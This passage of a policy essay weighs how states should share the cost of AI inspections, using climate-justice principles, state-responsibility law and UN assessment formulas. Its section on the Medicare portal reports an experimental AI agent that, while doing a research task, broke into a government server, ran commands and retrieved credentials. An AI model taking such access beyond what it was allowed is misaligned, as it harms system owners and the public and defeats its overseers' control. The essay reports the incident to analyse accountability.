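Many past emitters are dead, so those who want to charge for old emissions usually charge states or firms, which outlive their members. Critics answer that a state's duties must come from the duties of individuals, which end at death. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but it would matter for an AI treaty only once most of the contributors had died, for example if payments ran until 2070. Negotiators could avoid much of the dispute by fixing each state's debt now, even if payment took decades.

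The non-identity problem is a stranger objection. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so parents who had waited another month would have had a different child. Industrialisation changed where people lived, whom they met and when they had children, so a woman born in Dhaka in 2000 would almost certainly not exist if the industrial countries had never burned coal. As long as her life is worth living, their emissions have not made her worse off, and it is hard to say how those countries wronged her.

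Derek Parfit, the philosopher who made the problem famous, meant it as a puzzle about how to evaluate outcomes, and Mintz-Woo says that Parfit did not intend it to cancel anyone's duties. Others have concluded that it does. The problem is one reason some philosophers moved from the polluter-pays principle to the beneficiary-pays principle, though Laura García-Portela disputes that the move gives them much advantage.

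The problem largely does not arise when the history is only about a decade long. Roughly five in six people alive today are ten or older, so they were conceived before Google published the Transformer. If an AI system destroys such a patient's hospital records, she can compare her life with the one she would have had without the attack, because she would have existed either way. Small children are an exception, and the number of people it covers will grow every year. But the hospital can also claim for its own losses, and it would have existed whoever its patients were.

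### When a company's conduct counts as a state's

Under international law, a state is responsible for a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the tests in articles that it adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and lawyers mostly accept them as an accurate account of the law. A private firm's conduct can count as the state's in these situations:

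- The law gives the firm some governmental power, and the firm is using it, as when a company runs a prison.
- The firm acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- The state afterwards acknowledges the conduct and adopts it as its own. Iran did this in 1979, when its government endorsed the students who had seized the American embassy.

Taxing a company or buying its products is not enough to make a state responsible for what the company does. Even heavy support may not be enough. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to attribute the Contra rebels' abuses in Nicaragua to the United States, which had financed and equipped the rebels, because there was not enough evidence that the United States had effective control of the operations in question.

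Autonomous systems might complicate these tests. The legal scholar Jaemin Lee suggests that AI may eventually exceed human control so far that holding a creator or owner responsible would be problematic if they did not know what the system was doing. An article on autonomous weapons in Verfassungsblog (2024) rejects this and argues that existing rules of attribution can cover current and future systems. The second view is more convincing where a government runs the system itself, because the government chose to use something it could not fully predict. Where a private firm runs it, the law still requires a link between the state and the firm, and the system's autonomy does not create one.

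States also have duties of due diligence, which require them to take reasonable care to prevent harm from their territory. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning, though the Court did not find that Albania had laid them. In its climate opinion of July 2025, the Court said that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate the emissions of private companies.

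*State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* argues that a state may be responsible well before deployment if, while developing or acquiring a military AI system, it fails to ensure that the system complies with international law. It is much less clear how much care a state must take over a private company's civilian training run. In 2015 a United Nations expert group recommended that states not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful acts by computer, but that norm is voluntary.

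### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model without the full set of safeguards in its public products. It asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but an agent (a system that takes actions by itself, such as browsing websites) running the model broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

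Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November 2026. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to send commands to the Medicare portal's server through the public interface, without an account or password. It read internal files and created a small test file.

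OpenAI first told Australia by email that it had no evidence the agent had obtained credentials, but later said in a statement that the agent had retrieved some (IT-Online, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026). Neither account lists patient records among what the agent obtained. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, said the agent had opened both public and non-public files (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

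OpenAI missed the breach for 54 days. In July, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it began a review of past activity, and it found the breach on 11 August. It then waited another 30 days to tell anyone in Australia. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) treats this delay as a separate failure by the company. Although the software's makers did not intend its actions, people at OpenAI decided when to report them.

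OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that this was a mistake. OpenAI apologised publicly in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). OpenAI also said it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing old records for similar incidents, so the contributor was already paying for part of the clean-up.

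Australia also made mistakes. Its systems did not detect the intrusion, and Kwon agreed that it might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff did not see it for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the fault on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

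Albanese then set up a taskforce, and his government began to consider compulsory reporting of AI incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Australia also joined more than 20 other countries in calling for control of frontier AI. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney said Australia had no federal oversight of AI models.

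The United States did much less. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* points out that there is no suggestion Washington ordered the intrusion, and the US government seems to have said nothing in public about the Medicare case. It was also a victim, since OpenAI's agents had got into American government sites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's. At the United Nations that week, Donald Trump attacked calls to slow AI, according to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing*.

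Under current law, the breach is almost certainly not attributable to the United States. OpenAI was not using governmental power, the government did not direct the agent, and it has not adopted the break-in as its own. It has promoted American AI to its allies as "trusted technology", but that falls well short of endorsing the break-in. States also disagree about whether reading files on another government's server breaks international law when nothing is damaged, so the United States might not have been responsible even if the breach were attributable to it.

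A claim that the United States did not exercise due diligence would be stronger, though it would probably fail too. The US government had accepted in the Bletchley Declaration that advanced models could do serious harm and that cybersecurity was a particular concern. An executive order of October 2023 required developers to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. But no binding rule clearly required the United States to supervise private training runs, and there is no public evidence that it knew of the breach before Australia did. Albania's silence about the mines, by contrast, was culpable because Albania must have known about them. The United States would have more trouble defending its lack of oversight if the same thing happened in 2027, because it now has notice of this specific danger.

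Australia could pursue the company instead. Breaking into restricted data is a federal offence there, but an AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot intend anything. A prosecutor would have to prove fault in the person or company that deployed it. A lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* said this would be very difficult. Cross-border civil claims are also awkward. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. The claim did not go ahead, but it raised hard questions about which country's courts and laws would apply.

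An AI treaty could settle in one article whether states are responsible for what their private firms do. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states bear international responsibility for national activities in space even when private companies carry them out. With a similar rule for frontier AI, the United States would answer for OpenAI's agents much as it does for a private American rocket. The fact that private firms did the work is therefore a good defence for pioneers under existing law, but a weak argument about what a new treaty should require.

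The argument that private firms did the work also leaves out what governments contributed. They paid for university research, trained scientists, gave visas to foreign ones and decided how lightly to regulate. A state that did all this would have contributed to the risk even if it never trained a model itself.

### Who in the pioneer state would pay?

In their 2008 article *Climate Change Justice*, the American law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argue that when the United States pays for past emissions, the cost falls on present-day Americans, many of whom did nothing wrong. Treating a country as a single wrongdoer hides this. In the AI case, the taxpayers would include a nurse in Ohio who has never used a chatbot and an engineer who left an AI laboratory because she thought it was reckless.

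One reply is that citizens often pay for things they did not do. They repay earlier governments' loans, and they pay when their country loses a case in an international court. Posner and Sunstein could accept this and still ask why fault should justify another such debt when most of the people paying it are not at fault.

Another reply is that voters share some of the responsibility because they chose the governments that let the firms go ahead. This argument is weak, since many people voted for the losing side and frontier AI was hardly an issue in most elections. It would also have an odd result in an AI treaty: Americans would owe something for having elected their leaders, while Chinese citizens, who have much less say, would owe nothing for the same conduct.

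The comparison with the victims is more persuasive. When a foreign company's AI agent breaks into an Australian government server, Australian taxpayers will bear the cost unless help comes from abroad. They are at least as blameless as the nurse, and they had no power over how the United States regulated OpenAI. Refusing to charge the pioneer state therefore leaves other innocent people with the cost, though this doesn't prove that the nurse should pay the whole bill.

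The best reply for AI is that the state can pass the cost on to the firms. Suppose inspections cost 600 million dollars a year and the pioneer's share is 400 million. The pioneer could raise all of it through a levy on large training runs, which would fall on the few firms that carry them out. Doing the same for past emissions would be harder, because the emitters included nearly every household and many companies that no longer exist. The nurse would pay nothing directly, although her hospital might pay a little more for its software.

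This works much better for a funding duty, where the yearly cost is predictable, than for repairing a disaster. A firm that causes losses far greater than its assets will go bankrupt, and a levy collected afterwards would fall on its more careful competitors. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* notes that the state sometimes has to act as the reinsurer of last resort for nuclear accidents, when losses exceed private insurance cover. If an AI treaty did the same, the nurse would contribute to the largest claims after all, unless the pioneer had made its firms build up a fund beforehand.

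## Should the states that gain most from AI pay?

A levy on large training runs takes money from the firms that do the training. Negotiators could go further and charge whoever profits from frontier AI, regardless of who caused the danger. They would then not have to settle who knew what in 2017 or whether a rival would have published the Transformer anyway. The charge could also reach rich states that have trained no models but whose banks and pension funds may be making large profits from other countries' models.

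### The neighbour's driveway

*On Benefiting from Injustice* (Butt 2007) gives the standard argument for making people pay when they did nothing wrong. In its example, four farmers live on an island, and each needs 200 kilos of a root crop a year to survive. A works from dawn to dusk and grows 700 kilos, while B, C and D work five hours a day and grow 200 each. D then secretly diverts an underground river to take B's and C's water, but she botches it. Her crop and C's both fail, while B's harvest rises to 400 kilos through no action by B. D kills herself, and C will starve unless A or B gives her 200 kilos.

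The philosopher David Miller listed four connections that can make someone responsible for fixing a bad situation: causing it, being morally to blame for it, having the capacity to fix it, and belonging to the same community as the victim. On the island only capacity is left, so the duty would fall on A, who has the most to spare. Butt finds this hard to accept, since A worked for her surplus, while B has his only because of the act that ruined C. He therefore adds benefit as a fifth connection.

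Somebody clearly has to help C, because she will die otherwise. Butt thinks beneficiaries can owe something even when the victim is in no such danger, and he defends this with a case that Robert Fullinwider had used against the idea. While a homeowner is on holiday, an enemy of his neighbour switches a paving crew's instructions, and the crew resurfaces the homeowner's drive instead of the neighbour's. Butt supposes that the neighbour paid £500. Fullinwider says the homeowner owes him nothing, because he never asked for a new drive. Butt replies that the example is persuasive only because it seems to offer a choice between paying £500 and paying nothing. If the homeowner would happily have paid £200 for the work, he can give the neighbour £200 and still be no worse off than before he left.

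The duty therefore has a ceiling. If the victim lost $L$, the wrongdoer has paid back $W$, and the beneficiary gained $G$, the beneficiary owes at most

$$\min(G,\;L-W)$$

In the power cut, the poor bystander lost 60 units. Suppose factories in the rich bystander took over orders that the poor bystander's factories couldn't fill, and gained 15 units. The rich bystander owes up to 15 if the latecomer refuses to pay, and up to 10 if the latecomer pays 50.

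Butt argues for the duty on the grounds that moral agents should want injustice undone as well as avoid committing it. Keeping the proceeds of a theft while condemning it "undermines the condemnation," in Butt's words.

In climate ethics, Page (2012) applies the idea to whole states in *Give it up for climate change*, arguing that those benefiting most from the activities that cause climate change should bear most of the cost of preventing it. This is much broader than Butt's claim, because much coal-burning wronged nobody in any ordinary sense.

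### Stolen books, warm flats and public lakes

The narrowest version of the principle covers only gains from a wrong. Some gains in AI fit that description. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a claim over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But that money rightly goes to authors and publishers, and it does nothing for people whom a dangerous model might hurt. To use this version, the inspection treaty would need a relevant wrong, such as a firm releasing a model early by skipping safety tests it had promised to run. Even then, only the gain from the head start would count.

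A wider version covers gains from activities that endanger others, even if nobody did wrong. In a 2012 article, Page bases this version on the law of unjust enrichment. In the textbook case, a debtor mistakenly pays the same debt twice, and the creditor has to return the second payment despite having done nothing wrong.

However, Page (2024), in *Benefiting at the Expense of Climate Change*, concludes that the law doesn't fit climate change. A claimant has to show a defective transfer, not just that one person gained and another lost from the same activity. The people in an upstairs flat gain when their downstairs neighbour heats hers, but they don't owe her anything for the gas. Recipients can also defend themselves by showing that they spent the money in good faith on something they wouldn't otherwise have bought, or that they paid a fair price for what they received. The second defence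 would protect nearly everyone who buys AI, including a hospital in the rich bystander that pays the market rate for a model.

Climate ethicists can argue that heavy emitters took other people's shares of the atmosphere, but a firm that trains an AI model doesn't use up anything that belonged to a poor state with no part in building it, except perhaps some of that state's safety.

Page responded in 2024 by bringing moral wrongdoing back into the argument. States and large companies kept profiting from excess emissions after they knew the science and had endorsed the goal of limiting warming. He compares them to someone who legally sells a dwindling supply of water from a public lake, knowing that others depend on it. This is close to a third version of the principle, which covers gains that people knowingly accept. Even Fullinwider concedes that someone who knowingly and willingly benefits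 from a wrong may have to bear part of the cost.

The knowing version suits AI better than the other two. Many of the states that acknowledged the danger at Bletchley in November 2023 kept seeking AI investment. Counting gains only from that date would leave out hardly any of them, because most of the money came later. Nvidia, the American company whose chips train most frontier models, made a profit of about $4 billion in the year to January 2023 and about $120 billion in the year to January 2026. The baseline date therefore matters much less here than it did for published ideas.

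The argument that states should pay if they knowingly gained from AI still needs an account of what they did wrong, since there is no agreed fair share of frontier training for them to exceed. A state that signed the Bletchley Declaration and then tested its firms' models carefully has arguably done what it said should be done. The argument probably works only against states that profited without taking such care.

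The choice of version also changes how much is owed. Page explains that the unjustly enriched give up their gain minus their reasonable costs, while the wrongfully enriched give up all their profits, including later ones. Suppose a firm spends 6 units on a model, earns 10 from it, and invests the remaining 4, which grow to 12. It would owe 4 for unjust enrichment and 12 for wrongful enrichment.

### Coincidence or connection?

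Huseby (2015) argues in *Should the beneficiaries pay?* that the beneficiary-pays principle is implausible, both for climate change and in general, and should be rejected.

Mintz-Woo reports the common objection that people don't choose their benefits, since nobody alive today had a say in whether to receive the gains from past emissions, and the objection that giving up large gains may be unreasonably demanding once they are built into a person's life. Butt's ceiling partly answers these objections, because it leaves nobody worse off than if the wrong had never happened, but it doesn't help with benefits that can't be handed over. A woman whose cancer an AI system spotted early has gained enormously but has nothing she could return. The complaint about choice is weaker for AI than for climate, because most companies and governments that use frontier models decided to buy them, and a government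 can raise its share through taxes without asking the woman for anything.

A deeper objection is that the link between gain and duty looks coincidental. Suppose two states are equally rich, one from AI chips and the other from whisky. Neither has harmed the poor bystander, and it isn't obvious why the first should owe it more. *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* calls the principle "source sensitive", meaning that it gives moral weight to the gain and the loss having come from the same source. Butt would reply that the chip money is a distortion that a wrong introduced into an otherwise fair distribution. This reply depends on there having been a wrong. In *‘A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable’*, Butt (2014) later considers whether the argument can be extended to other gains from someone else's loss.

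*The Normative Implications of Benefiting from Injustice* (2014) takes the middle position that a strong duty to give up innocent gains arises only when certain other factors are present, and that these factors explain why benefiting from a wrong can differ from benefiting from someone's bad luck. *On corrective and distributive requirements* (2025) argues that the beneficiary-pays principle is defensible only as a matter of distributive justice (who should have what), not as a way of correcting a wrong. If that is right, the principle is much less independent of distributive justice. The rich bystander's 15 units would matter because they are an undeserved gain, and negotiators would have to explain why they were ignoring undeserved gains from whisky.

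Barry and Wiens (2014) argue that defenders of the principle have neglected cases where it is implausible to charge innocent beneficiaries. On their view, keeping a gain is typically objectionable because it sustains the harm, not because it is a gain. Negotiators can therefore ask whether a beneficiary is helping to sustain the harm. A bank whose subscription fees help pay for the next unsafe training run is doing so. The factories that picked up some extra orders are not, unless their profits are the only money available to cover the poor bystander's losses.

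In *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, Barry and Kirby (2017) answer several objections to the beneficiary-pays principle and conclude that it is worth developing, although some forms of it won't work. Their discussion of what "benefit" means is particularly useful for AI. On the usual test, people benefit from something if they are better off than they would have been without it. Butt instead compares their position with what it would have been if the parties had dealt with each other justly and by consent.

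Some white-owned businesses in South Africa said they would have done better without apartheid, yet they still seem to owe something for the profits they made under it. This case is a problem for both tests. Barry and Kirby suggest that people can also benefit simply because something puts them in a good state, such as comfort or pleasure, whatever would have happened otherwise.

For an AI treaty, these tests can produce very different bills. Suppose the pioneer earned 100 units from frontier AI last year, and would have earned 80 if every firm had followed proper safety rules. It gained 100 compared with a world without frontier AI, but only 20 compared with a world where every firm was careful. If it would have earned 110 in that careful world, because customers trusted careful firms more, it hasn't gained from carelessness at all. Yet on the South African reasoning it might still owe something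 for the 100. Drafters of a formula that charges "gains from AI" have to specify the comparison, and that choice would probably affect the bill more than the percentage.

### Who has gained so far?

The United Nations body for trade and development publishes some of the best-known figures on the AI market, but they are about companies. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors, the chips used for large-scale AI computation, at 90% in the third quarter of 2024. It also reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft control more than two thirds of the global cloud market. These shares show that a few American firms dominate, but they don't settle which states gain. A Taiwanese company manufactures Nvidia's most advanced chips on Dutch machines, and investors all over the world own its shares. (UNCTAD adds that countries in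 the Global South supply content moderation and rare-earth metals, so some of the gain may have been made at their expense.)

Different measures of gain put different states at the top:

| Measure | States near the top | Rough figures |
|---|---|---|
| Company profit | United States, then Taiwan and South Korea | Nvidia $120 billion in the year to January 2026; TSMC $55 billion and SK Hynix $30 billion in 2025 |
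| Chip profit compared with the economy | Taiwan, far ahead of the United States | TSMC's profit about 6% of Taiwan's output; Nvidia's about 0.4% of America's |
| Share of working-age people using AI | United Arab Emirates and Singapore; United States 24th | 64%, 61% and 28% at the end of 2025 |
| Number of users | India among the leaders | About 100 million weekly users of ChatGPT in early 2026 |
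| Military advantage | Probably the United States and China | No public figure |

Company profit is the easiest measure of gain to look up, but it gives strange results. It would charge chip and memory makers even for profits unrelated to AI. It would charge OpenAI and Anthropic nothing for 2025 because both made losses, although they were building some of the systems that inspectors would most want to see. Taiwan would be among the largest payers, but it probably couldn't sign the treaty because most governments don't recognise it as a state.

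Profits also spread beyond the firms that earn them. Mintz-Woo notes that oil money reaches shareholders, janitors and the shops where the janitors buy their groceries, and that nobody records where it goes. Norway's government pension fund owned about 1.3% of Nvidia at the end of 2025, a stake worth roughly $60 billion, or more than $10,000 for every Norwegian. Few states have probably gained as much per person from shares in a foreign chip company, and a measure based on where firms have their headquarters would not count that gain.

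Tax revenue is an attractive measure of gain because the government itself receives the money. But it depends more on accounting rules than on gains from AI. Many American technology companies book foreign profits in Ireland, and a law of July 2025 lets firms in the United States deduct the full cost of much new equipment at once, so a company filling data centres with chips may pay little tax for years. If tax revenue were the measure, the pioneer could reduce what it owes under the treaty by giving its firms another deduction.

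Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* provides the figures on use, which are the closest available substitute for a ranking of countries by productivity gains. They are a poor substitute, because someone who asks for a birthday poem counts as much as an engineer who finishes a week's work in a day. A country that pioneered AI would still find them attractive as a basis for payment, since the United States ranks 24th.

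The gains to users could be larger than any of the profits. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month, and estimated in 2025 that it had been worth $97 billion to them over the previous year. The main providers' American revenue from it was only about $7 billion. If negotiators counted gains like these, India would rank high by number of users, even though it has no frontier developer. It might rank lower in dollars, because poorer people would accept less money to stop using AI.

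Military advantage is the hardest gain to measure. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but it is hard to tell from agreed spending how much the Pentagon gained. No military would tell inspectors how much its targeting had improved. Adding up every state's gains also makes little sense, because one state's military advantage is largely its rival's disadvantage.

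Negotiators might instead charge states for what they gain from the treaty itself. This seems unfair to the poor bystander state, which would receive one of the largest bills because its power grid's old, badly protected equipment gives it the most to gain from inspections.

### Paying first and collecting later

Pioneer states can also say that they have greatly benefited other countries. Mintz-Woo's chapter describes a principle that he and Justin Leroux developed, "polluter pays, then receives", which allows for such claims. They treat each unit of emissions as having many effects for which the emitter neither pays nor is paid. Most are harmful, but a warmer climate may bring tourists to Sweden and better grapes to Oregon. Under the principle, the emitter must pay everyone it harms, in proportion to the harm, before it can collect from those who gained.

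A rule that winners must pay can't apply to all of them. Under climate change, a passive winner gains without changing anything, like a farmer whose existing vines produce better wine. An active winner gains by adapting, such as by moving to new land or planting at a different time, and keeps the proceeds because they were earned. Also, if everyone had to surrender profits connected with climate change, no firm would have a financial reason to install green energy or invest in adaptation research.

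The same problem arises in AI, where some firms profit from its dangers by selling protection against automated cyberattacks or tools for testing models. A crude beneficiary-pays rule would take their profits along with everyone else's and discourage them from protecting the poor bystander's power grid. Exempting active winners avoids this problem.

Pioneers would get credit for only some of the benefits their work produces. Suppose a pioneer's work imposes 60 units of costs on the poor bystander, produces a windfall of 20 for people in the rich bystander who did nothing to earn it, and allows firms in the latecomer to make 50 by redesigning their products. If the pioneer could subtract every benefit from the costs, the balance would be 10 in its favor. Under "polluter pays, then receives", it pays the poor bystander 60, collects 20 from the rich bystander, and can't claim any of the latecomer's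 50, which leaves it 40 worse off. The poor bystander gets the full 60 even if the pioneer never collects the 20.

The pioneer sold much of what it would call a gift. A hospital that subscribes to a model has already paid for the benefit, even if it would have paid more. The pioneer's best claims are for things it gave away, such as published methods and released weights. But a firm has to do a lot of work to make money from a research paper, so it is an active winner. The passive winners are more likely to be patients whose treatment became cheaper, and few governments would want to charge them.

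One of Mintz-Woo's examples is more generous to pioneers. An innovator finds a very efficient way to train people, which makes her a lot of money and gives society many more medical experts. He thinks society could justify paying her extra for the wider benefits, however much profit she has already made. By analogy, the other states might subsidise a pioneer's public health research. That subsidy would be a separate payment to encourage useful work, and would not justify the pioneer withholding its contribution to inspections.

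### Charging a share of the proceeds

Under two international agreements, users of a resource pay a share of what they take from it, whether or not they have done anything wrong. Article 82 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea covers oil, gas and minerals from the continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from the coast. Coastal states agreed to share some of the revenue in return for keeping rights over this outer shelf. The coastal state pays nothing for a site's first five years of production, then 1% of the value or volume in the sixth year. The rate rises by one percentage point a year until the twelfth year, then stays at 7%. The International Seabed Authority distributes the money to other parties to the convention, with particular regard to the poorest and the landlocked. A developing country that is a net importer of the mineral is exempt from paying.

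A field producing $1 billion a year for 20 years would therefore generate $840 million in payments, or 4.2% of the value of its output. Article 82 has raised nothing so far, because no site that triggers the duty has produced for long enough. If a treaty applied the same schedule to each AI model, it would probably never raise anything, since few frontier models earn much money after five years. To raise money, the schedule would have to apply to a company's whole AI business.

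The Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, collects money directly from companies. It covers digital sequence information, mainly genetic sequences stored in databases, which a drug company can use without visiting a plant's home country. Companies above a certain size in industries that use such data should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, and at least half of the money is meant for indigenous peoples and local communities. The listed industries include AI services related to genetic data.

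The Cali Fund is weak because companies "should" pay but don't have to. The first company to pay, a British start-up called TierraViva AI, gave $1,000 in 2025, and the large drug companies did not quickly follow. In an AI treaty, the fund's rates would raise ample money for inspections. One per cent of Nvidia's profit for the year to January 2026 is $1.2 billion, twice the annual cost of $600 million in the earlier example. But a loss-making developer with $20 billion in revenue would owe nothing under the profit rate and $20 million under the revenue rate, so an AI treaty shouldn't let firms choose between them.

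### Windfalls that have not arrived

The best-known proposal to share the gains from AI is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI published in 2020. An AI firm would promise to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough could produce them, typically more than 1% of the world's total output. The researchers thought firms might agree because a promise about a remote possibility costs little today. In their illustrative schedule, a firm gives away nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

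World output in 2025 was about $117 trillion, so the first threshold is $117 billion in profit. Nvidia only just passed it, with $120 billion in the year to January 2026, and would have owed about $30 million if the schedule applied to chip makers. A firm with profits of 2% of world output, or $2.3 trillion, would owe about $245 billion. The clause was meant to share out enormous wealth after it arrived, so it is badly suited to paying inspectors, who need salaries while the firms are still making losses.

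No major developer has signed it. OpenAI came closest to the idea in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything beyond that going to the non-profit that controlled the company. UNCTAD describes OpenAI's later plan to restructure as a response to the need for capital. The restructuring, which took effect in October 2025, removed the cap and gave the non-profit about 26% of the company instead. A company can easily promise to share profits that are still remote, but the promise becomes harder to keep as those profits get closer.

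More recent proposals put less weight on waiting for a windfall. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Claire Dennis and colleagues compare three things that could be shared: resources such as computing power and data, access to AI systems, and part of the money AI earns. Saffron Huang and Sam Manning argued the same year for spreading ownership and access early, before wealth concentrates in a few firms.

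A pioneer may well prefer to pay in access, since running a model for a few more hospitals costs it much less than the hospitals would have to pay. It is safer to let the poor bystander use a model on the pioneer's servers than to hand over the weights of a frontier model, because the provider can monitor use and cut off access after an attack. Handing over the weights gives up both controls and so adds to the risk the payment was meant to compensate for.

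## Should the richest states pay, whatever they did or gained?

Suppose again that one state grew rich from AI chips and another grew equally rich from whisky. Under the ability-to-pay principle, both owe the same amount for inspections, because negotiators look only at how much each state has.

### Ninety units, thirty and nine

In *Global environment and international inequality*, Shue argues that when parties are already bound to contribute to something together, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. He doubts that anyone can derive this principle from a deeper one, so he explains its appeal with an example. A has 90 units of income, B has 30 and C has 9, with each unit worth $100 a year. If everyone pays a third, C's income falls from $900 to $600, below the $750 C needs to survive, even though C pays only 3 units and A pays 30.

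A could instead pay 36 units and B 7, which raises the same 43 units while C pays nothing. A would still have 54 units, more than B and C combined.

Shue's rule about cleaning up one's own mess depends on the existing inequality being unfair. This rule applies however A got its 90 units, even if it earned them all honestly. That helps in a negotiation, because the pioneer can agree to pay more without admitting that it did anything wrong in 2017.

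The weak point in Shue's principle is its condition that everyone is already bound to contribute. Mintz-Woo reports the objection that being able to pay for something doesn't create a duty to pay for it, and that if it did, the money should go to the worst problems people can fix, which might be poverty or disease. A rich bystander state with $10 million to spare could reasonably ask why it should hire AI inspectors rather than buy malaria nets. Shue's principle divides the cost of a shared project, but it doesn't show that a state must join. It can set the rich bystander's fair share once that state has signed the treaty, but the danger to the state's own banks and hospitals is a better reason to sign than its wealth.

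### What contributors leave unpaid

Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, gives ability to pay a smaller role. Contributors pay first, for the harm they caused, unless paying would push them below a decent standard of living. The wealthy then cover what Caney calls the Remainder: harm from the emissions of people now dead, from natural changes in the climate, and from emissions that poor people need for a decent life.

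The Remainder would look different for AI. Few contributors have died, but some firms will go bankrupt, and a treaty with a baseline of November 2023 would excuse earlier contributions. Attackers can also use released weights, so investigators will sometimes be unable to identify the attacker or even establish that they used AI. Caney includes natural warming in the Remainder because a flood does the same damage to its victims whatever caused it. The same reasoning supports helping a hospital that has lost its records, even if nobody yet knows who or what broke in.

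In the power cut, the fault version of contributor-pays left the poor bystander with 20 of the 60 units of losses. Suppose the pioneer, the latecomer and the rich bystander earn 60%, 30% and 10% of their combined income. If they split the 20 in those proportions, the poor bystander bears none of the losses. The pioneer pays 12, the rich bystander pays 2, and the latecomer pays 6 on top of the 40 it already owes.

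Caney thinks that among equally rich people, those whose wealth came about unjustly should pay more. Both groups can object that taxing the rich slows growth and limits their freedom, but only those whose wealth came about justly can also claim to be entitled to it. He applies this to any unjustly acquired wealth, including fortunes from the slave trade, and says his principle still needs a formula for dividing the bill between the two groups. His view seems right as ethics, but it would work very badly in an AI treaty, because delegates would have to settle the history of colonialism before they could hire inspectors.

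If AI makes the world much richer, people in 2050 will be better able to pay than people today, which might be a reason to leave the cost to them. Caney rejects the same argument about climate change because preventing the damage costs less than adapting to it later, and because it is wrong to let people suffer an injury on the understanding that someone will compensate them. Both reasons apply to AI inspections, which are of no use after a disaster. A government could still borrow to pay for inspections now and repay the debt when people are richer.

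### How the United Nations turns income into a share

An AI treaty could copy an existing formula. In the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024), member states reaffirmed that they should divide the organisation's costs "broadly according to capacity to pay", and they set each member's percentage of the regular budget for 2025 to 2027. The basic method dates from the scale for 2001 to 2003:

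1. Statisticians take each state's gross national income (GNI), which is what its residents earn in a year at home and abroad. They convert it to US dollars, usually at market exchange rates, and average it over several years.
2. For states below the World Bank's high-income line, they subtract 12.5% of the state's foreign debt, as if it were repaying the debt over eight years.
3. If the remaining income per head is below the world average, they make a second cut, equal to 80% of the percentage shortfall. States above the average make up the difference.
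4. They raise any share below 0.001% to that floor.
5. They limit each least developed country, a UN category for very poor and vulnerable states, to 0.01%.
6. They limit every other state to 22%, and the rest cover the excess.

The statisticians do all this twice, with averages over three years and six years, and then take the mean of the two results.

For a state below the high-income line and the world average, steps 2 and 3 amount to

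$$\text{assessable income}=(Y-0.125D)\left(1-0.8\,\frac{w-y}{w}\right)$$

where $Y$ is national income, $D$ is foreign debt, $y$ is income per head after the debt deduction, and $w$ is the world average income per head.

Suppose the poor bystander has 25 million people, an income of $50 billion and foreign debts of $40 billion. The debt deduction is $5 billion, which leaves $45 billion, or $1,800 a head. That is 85% below a world average of $12,000, so the second cut is 68% and the assessable income falls to $14.4 billion. This is 0.0144% of a world income of $100 trillion. If the state is also a least developed country, the limit reduces its share to 0.01%. It would then pay $60,000 towards inspections costing $600 million a year, instead of the $300,000 it would owe on its unadjusted income.

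Shue might think even $60,000 is too much. His third principle is that people without enough for a decent life shouldn't have to bear the cost of their own cooperation, so the other states might also have to pay for the officials who receive the inspectors.

National income is only a rough measure of what a state can afford, and the UN's *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) calls it a first approximation. In 1995 a UN working group agreed that disposable income would be better in theory, because it includes money that migrants send home. But by June 2024 only 65 members had supplied that figure for 2022. National income also leaves out rises in share prices, so it includes the dividends Norway receives from Nvidia but not the increase in the value of its shares.

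The 22% limit has little to do with ability to pay. It helps only the United States, which earns about a quarter of the world's income, and it was 25% until American pressure lowered it at the end of 2000. An AI treaty that copied the UN scale would give a discount only to the United States, the state that most clearly pioneered AI.

### Japan pays for a race it isn't in

With the 2025–27 shares, and if every UN member joined, the $600 million would divide like this:

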